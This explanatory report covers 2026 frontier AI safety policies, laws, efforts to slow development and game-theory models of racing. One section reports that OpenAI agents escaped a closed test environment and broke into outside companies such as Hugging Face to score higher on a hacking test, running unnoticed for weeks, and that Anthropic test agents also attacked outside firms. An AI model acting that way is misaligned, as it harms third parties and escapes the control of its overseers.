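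Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic believed in the danger, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. They point out that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. But they had always doubted that it would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. So the old promise may have been worth less than it appeared, and much of what was lost is outsiders' belief that Anthropic would keep it.

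The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. Karnofsky credits it with getting many separate teams to work on filters that stop people from extracting help with biological and chemical weapons. He thinks it worked mainly because it set a public goal that leaders supported, not because of the threat of a pause. His view gained support in October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met a goal for automated attacks on its own safeguards more than two months early, although missing it would not have stopped any training.

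The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these judgements remain. Anthropic set it at a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace of progress. METR estimated Anthropic's recent speed-up at just below a doubling, but its range extended well to either side. METR used a different baseline, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but with a range that wide, people could argue that Anthropic had or had not crossed the threshold. Under the new policy, crossing it would require an outside review of the risk report if Anthropic had removed important information from the public version, but would not by itself require a pause.

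In November 2026 Anthropic withheld new advanced models from general release and delayed its next training run by six weeks. Amodei described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No written threshold seems to have triggered the delay. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can show restraint without a binding rule, but rivals and the public could not have predicted the delay and have no assurance that Anthropic would do it again.

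Amodei promises more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for this, and thezvi doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic would recognise the moment and act on it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers also tie their safeguards to what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to say it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

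Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. Google DeepMind says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. That condition is easiest to defend for security against theft, because guarding one model protects the public very little if a thief can steal an equally dangerous one from a company with weaker security.

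It is sensible for a single developer to make its promise conditional on rivals keeping theirs, because this protects it from losing customers and influence to someone less careful. But if every developer does this, one company's lapse frees all the others, whereas unconditional promises would still bind them. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one lapse, which would end all five conditional promises, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twelve developers it is about 72%.

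OpenAI's extra conditions make this chain reaction less likely, because a rival's lapse does not automatically free OpenAI from its own commitments. But the check on overall risk gets easier to pass as more dangerous systems reach the market, because each new release adds less risk. Developers may also act on a mistaken belief about a rival. Under the 2024 wording of its policy, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards because another company was merely on track to pass a threshold.

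In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic starts with weaker promises and strengthens them only if its rivals have strong safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead. One careless developer can therefore keep the stronger promises from ever taking effect. Even careful developers might all wait for proof that the others are careful too, and they can't easily inspect one another's safeguards. Anthropic hopes companies can avoid this accidental race to the bottom by openly demonstrating their precautions.

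A conditional promise to stop may still be the strongest kind that a company facing competition will keep. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that without regulation, no company can slow down alone.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments had tried to get the companies to make their promises together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

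The companies only partly kept their promise to publish frameworks. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so many of the 20 signatories had none two years after Seoul. xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version, and published one that August.

Companies that adopt a safety framework may not always follow it well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside experts had tested the model.

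The promise not to build or release an unsafe model is the hardest to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. The promise also made no exception for what rivals might do. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with it, because Anthropic now says it cannot promise to meet its recommended level of safety on its own. The commitments were voluntary, so nobody could penalise a company for falling short.

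### Shorter tests

A threshold is useful only if developers have time to find out whether a model has crossed it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

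The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

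This defence has some merit. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters with the best human entries in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days while the bounties took weeks or months. Frequent testing can also make the tests worse, and Anthropic lengthened its regular interval from three months to six in 2024 partly because its teams had been rushing.

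But a fast test detects only the faults it was designed to detect. Faster tests would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, for example, because none of the required tests were designed to measure it. People often find unexpected faults when they have time to explore a model without a fixed list of questions, and this is the kind of testing developers are most likely to drop when a launch date is tight.

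### What the law adds

Some of these voluntary practices are now mandatory in California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a launch.

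A legal duty to follow a framework also gives companies a reason to put less in it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, saying the policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be. thezvi sees the documents as one for the law and another "for real". Keeping them separate lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without legal risk, but a regulator can hold the company only to the SB 53 document.

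New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban.

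Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could reveal that a company ignores its own framework, which publishing the framework alone can't do.

None of the three state laws requires an official's approval before a release. Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. The White House accord that several developers signed later that year relies on them to police themselves.

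The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most frontier developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply and commits them to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from August 2026.

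The European Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model, but developers don't need its permission before releasing a model. The Commission would first have to learn of the danger and gather evidence, which could take longer than the few months a leading model stays ahead. Its power also covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw the model there, keep selling it elsewhere and go on using it to build the next one.

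## The attempts to slow AI development in 2026

In 2026 no law in the United States required a developer to get permission before training a stronger model. Some developers held back models or paused their own training, and several asked for a way to slow all developers at once. By the summer they were calling this "pacing", or slowing the development of the most capable models without ending it.

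### Claude Mythos and the June proposals

On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos but kept it from the public. Amodei later wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

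Anyone could check that Mythos was not on sale, so this promise was easier to verify than most of those that followed. But holding back a product doesn't slow research, and Anthropic's own researchers were already using Mythos by March. Tech Trenches also notes that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a worldwide way to pause AI development. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. It offered to pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The offer required nothing of Anthropic until somebody accepted it, and nobody had the access to check whether every rival had stopped.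 Five days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Fable 5 topped every major benchmark, The Next Web reports.

Less than a week after Anthropic's call, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world should eventually have a body that could help slow AI if necessary. In the same post, they said OpenAI was trying to build an automated AI researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

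Anthropic also asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, Quartz (2026) reports. Two days later, on 12 June, around the time of a tense dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, deployment of the company's newest models stopped. It had not resumed a week later, when thezvi wrote *AI #173*. The administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*). Developers could not tell exactly what the government wanted to review before a release. Officials were evidently willing to influence when particular models reached customers, but a developer can still train its next model during a staggered release.

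### Agents that broke into outside systems

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking ability. According to Hindustan Times, investigators inside and outside OpenAI agree that it lost control of more than 1,200 agents for weeks, and nobody noticed at first. Anthropic soon disclosed that it and a testing partner had accidentally left its test agents connected to the internet, and that the agents had attacked outside companies.

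These incidents stopped some work. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave its pretraining researchers security work and stopped developing new product features. Teams could return to their old jobs once they met set security criteria.

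The evaluator METR examined transcripts of the OpenAI agents with the company's permission, so outsiders know a good deal about what went wrong, but they rely entirely on the companies' statements for the length and scope of the pauses. Each company paused because its own systems had failed, and planned to resume at full speed once it had fixed them.

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than 1,200 of them eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

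The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts this with the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which came mostly from outside the leading companies. According to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Employees of xAI were missing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his opposition the same day, arguing that centralised regulation and predictions of doom were themselves more dangerous.

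The letter was easy to sign because it asked only for preparation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger. He argued that words like "emerging risks" let readers think of hacking while many signatories were thinking of extinction.

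John Schulman, who had left OpenAI for another AI company, signed the letter to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. In a race, a developer willing to slow down with the others may keep going if it thinks they would refuse, and the letter made refusal look less likely. The letter didn't commit any company to slow down, so no company lost anything by endorsing it.

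### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

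Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and carry out attacks, he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which provides the evaluators needed to check any later promise to slow down. Banks already have a similar arrangement with government supervisors, who work in their offices.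 OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, and METR's staff later examined Anthropic from the inside. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all publicly supported Amodei within nine hours, but they did not all mean the same thing. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from misuse, but companies could still race to automate their own research. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.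 He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know they wanted rules only to protect themselves.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. The statement gave no exact dates and no estimate of the cost. Brockman has said that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects for a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, though this may have been a separate effort. Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because new products kept coming out. On 29 September OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant, and a week earlier Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

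### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that "negative forces" were behind it and were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

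1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test, so the first layer dealt with a real weakness. The other layers make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

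The accord is much weaker on verification. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Nobody can fine a company for breaking its commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

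None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still train its next model as soon as its chips were free. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Trump had vowed that morning not to "stifle" the technology.

His refusal is the closest anyone came in 2026 to making a single decision about the pace of AI development. The heads of the leading developers had told him they wanted to slow down together, and his government had already influenced the release of two companies' models. He considered the pace of the whole American industry and chose not to slow it. However, an American president could not have set the pace in China, and a lasting limit would probably have needed Congress.

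### The proposals of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

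*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable moved to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller research projects continued, and he acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

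Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend.

These waits matter more the faster AI research becomes. If each model can start helping with its successor only after a wait of *d* days, at most 365/*d* such generations can follow one another in a year. The last row of the table comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

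| Wait before a model can help build the next | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure for a law) | 6 |
| 90 days (Amodei's higher figure) | 4 |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 1 |

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for about a third of the time until the next one. A 90-day wait would leave researchers working with a model at least two generations old. The proposed law would therefore have slowed the company already, while Anthropic's own rule is meant to slow it in an emergency that has not happened yet.

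In its statement, published the same day, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To pass the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor its models.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *P* to a passage cut into *N* pieces, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*), and a lower figure is better. If *P* is 10^(−1000), the perplexity is 10 with 1,000 pieces but about 6.3 with 1,250, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Developers cut text up in different ways, so they would have to agree on a method before comparing figures. UA.News reports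 that Pachocki has acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently.

OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but it named no threshold, date or enforcer. It did publish its perplexity over time, which gave rivals some commercially sensitive information. Amodei's plan would give a government agency the power to set thresholds and block models that lacked adequate safeguards. Neither plan had legal force at that point in 2026.

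### Whether the field slowed down

A leading developer can slow down for weeks or months without falling fatally behind its competitors. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public for about four months and still ended the year with more revenue than OpenAI and a record share sale. It then postponed its most important training run shortly before asking investors for more than $80 billion. OpenAI paused training its best models but kept launching products.

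There is no comparable evidence that the whole field slowed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and ranked the last one first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The time horizons that METR measures were also doubling faster that month than in its 2025 study. Xi Jinping's government did not offer to slow Chinese developers either.

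However, releases are a poor guide to what a pause in training achieved. A model that customers get in November may have finished pretraining months earlier, and Anthropic's delayed model would not have been ready in 2026 anyway. The summer pauses may also have slowed progress a little. Outsiders cannot test this without the companies' internal training schedules from before and after each pause. It should become clear in 2027 whether Anthropic's rivals used its six-week pause to get ahead.

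### The case against pacing

Many opponents of pacing fear that China would catch up, and Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote in September that democracies would create a serious security risk if they slowed down by more than their lead over China, and in November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Slowing down by six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and make American models harder to steal or distil.

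The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is convincing only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, and people familiar with those companies dispute that they do. Chip restrictions also make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and keep American dominance. Yet the two governments are beginning to cooperate on a smaller scale by setting up a hotline to report AI incidents to each other, a step Amodei welcomed.

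Antitrust law makes it risky for American companies to slow down together. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, and a joint promise to release models later could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed the July letter, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Developers can still pause separately, publish their safeguards and discuss technical standards. A law that made each of them wait 60 days would also avoid the problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. The companies most willing to slow down therefore need help from the president, who has refused to limit the speed of AI development.

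Critics also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect them from newcomers. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked others to slow down. Government tests, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait would be a small burden for a rich company but could be a heavy one for a small company that had just reached the frontier. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation because regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas AI companies are arguing openly to a wary public.

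The critics' best evidence is a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise that part, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law. Rules that apply only to developers at or near the frontier would spare most start-ups, but they would still make it harder for a new company to join the leaders.

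Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, argues that Amodei has planned carefully for controlling AI but not for controlling the officials who could switch it off. A government might use that power to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project notes that singling out one company would be harder under a simple rule, such as a computing limit that applies equally to every frontier developer, than under a system that depends on judging how risky each company is.

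Such a limit would also make a pause easier for outsiders to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next model, and the company decides which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, with auditors inside each company checking the totals. Developers would have to publish nearly all their safety research results, so a company that used its safety research compute to make its models more capable would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got free.

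The rule would leave only 5% of a company's compute for improving capabilities. This would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic, which has used most of its compute for training, research and internal work. But auditors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a company is being careful.

Some critics regard the warnings as marketing. The blog Tech Trenches lists how often the warnings came near a launch or a financial event. Three days after confidentially filing for its listing, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development. It also announced the November delay as news, although it had already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Many of Anthropic's statements would have fallen near a launch, filing or listing event by chance, because the company had at least six of them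 between June and November.

Anthropic's share price rose about 8% early on 30 November, so investors did not seem to regard the six-week delay as a heavy loss. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, which makes the rise hard to interpret. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because Anthropic could face legal action if it misled investors there. Moving engineers from new features to security also costs money, whether or not it improves a company's image. A company can benefit from looking careful and still be careful, and customers who value safety give it a reason to do both. But customers can reward only the caution they can see, and most of the restraint developers announced in 2026 took place inside their own data centres, out of customers' sight.

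## What economic models and game experiments say about racing

The executives who asked in 2026 for a way to slow down together described their companies as caught in a race. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, doubts that their position is a prisoner's dilemma. Economists can't observe what a developer would risk to win, but they can write down possible payoffs and work out what rational players would do. The results depend heavily on how dangerous racing is and how valuable a lead is.

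### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both go slowly, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each can expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time but the risk rises to 15%. The racer can expect 0.85 × 80 = 68 and the slow developer 0.85 × 20 = 17. If both race, each wins half the time and the risk is 25%, so each can expect 0.75 × 50 = 37.5.

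| | Second developer goes slowly | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer goes slowly | 47.5 each | First 17, second 68 |
| First developer races | First 68, second 17 | 37.5 each |

Racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does. If the other goes slowly, the developer gets 68 by racing and 47.5 by going slowly. If the other races, it gets 37.5 by racing and 17 by going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had gone slowly.

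Now make racing more dangerous, with a 45% risk if one developer races and 60% if both do.

| | Second developer goes slowly | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer goes slowly | 47.5 each | First 11, second 44 |
| First developer races | First 44, second 11 | 20 each |

A developer now does better by going slowly if its rival goes slowly (47.5 against 44), but still does better by racing if its rival races (20 against 11). Going slowly together and racing together are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects of the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival goes slowly, the expected payoff is 47.5*q* + 11(1 − *q*) for going slowly and 44*q* + 20(1 − *q*) for racing. Going slowly is better only if *q* is above 0.72. A developer that is 70% sure that its rival will go slowly will therefore race, even though both would prefer that both go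 slowly.

Public statements such as the employees' letter of July 2026 raise *q*. That can help in the second game but not in the first, where racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to slow down.

If the risk with two racers rose to 80%, each would expect only 10 from racing and could get 11 by slowing down alone. The race would then end without any agreement. But the payoffs include only what the developers stand to lose. Even if a disaster also harmed millions of other people, the developers would still race in the first game, at a risk the public might never accept.

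### When cooperation lasts

Real developers can change speed over time and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* below 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

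The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is relative to two cutoffs. The two firms are in equilibrium when neither would gain by changing its strategy alone.

| Danger from racing, per unit of time | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is possible, and constant racing is not |

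Two firms that race advance faster by 1 − *g* than two that stay level with the threshold, so each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the danger is smaller than this, racing is better for both firms even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows down, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, a larger loss than when both slow down, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The leader will slow down alone only if the danger exceeds this larger loss.

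With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm gives up less speed by staying within the threshold.

Between the cutoffs, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have always done so, and if either races, both race from then on. Repeated interaction can therefore sustain cooperation that would fail if the firms chose only once. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. A firm that keeps new models to itself for a time *L* before deployment can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If *L* is too long, the firm gains more by racing than by continuing to pace.

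This gives a commercial reason to let outsiders monitor internal deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that resident evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking a company's unreleased models. Anthropic had several such models in 2026, so the delay matters in practice.

In the model, safety advances at the same rate however much the firms spend on it, and each firm cares only about its own profits. When the danger is below the lower cutoff, the two firms have no dilemma and would race even if they could sign a binding agreement. People who would suffer in a disaster but own no shares might view that race very differently. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also fit competition between the United States and China. A RAND model of the international contest suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

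### Cutting safety to get ahead

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns precautions instead of speed. In it, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

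A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those the cut raises the risk of disaster by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*. The resulting safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

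For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because they can tell when taking risks will help. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. It can be careful when its lead is comfortable, but when several teams compete, the top two are often close.

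Enmity has a large effect too. Halving it lowers the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They assume that the first success decides everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The first assumption fits poorly with chatbot development so far, where developers have overtaken one another every few months, although automated AI research could make a lead last longer.

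### Why firms might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number of competitors, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

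A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. The builder's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI has an expected payoff of −80, because it faces the same risk with no chance of winning the prize. So it enters, unless its own entry would add a lot to the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

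This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why some ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. A single firm can also help by credibly committing to caution, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. The three economists see a similar role for a government project that puts safety first.

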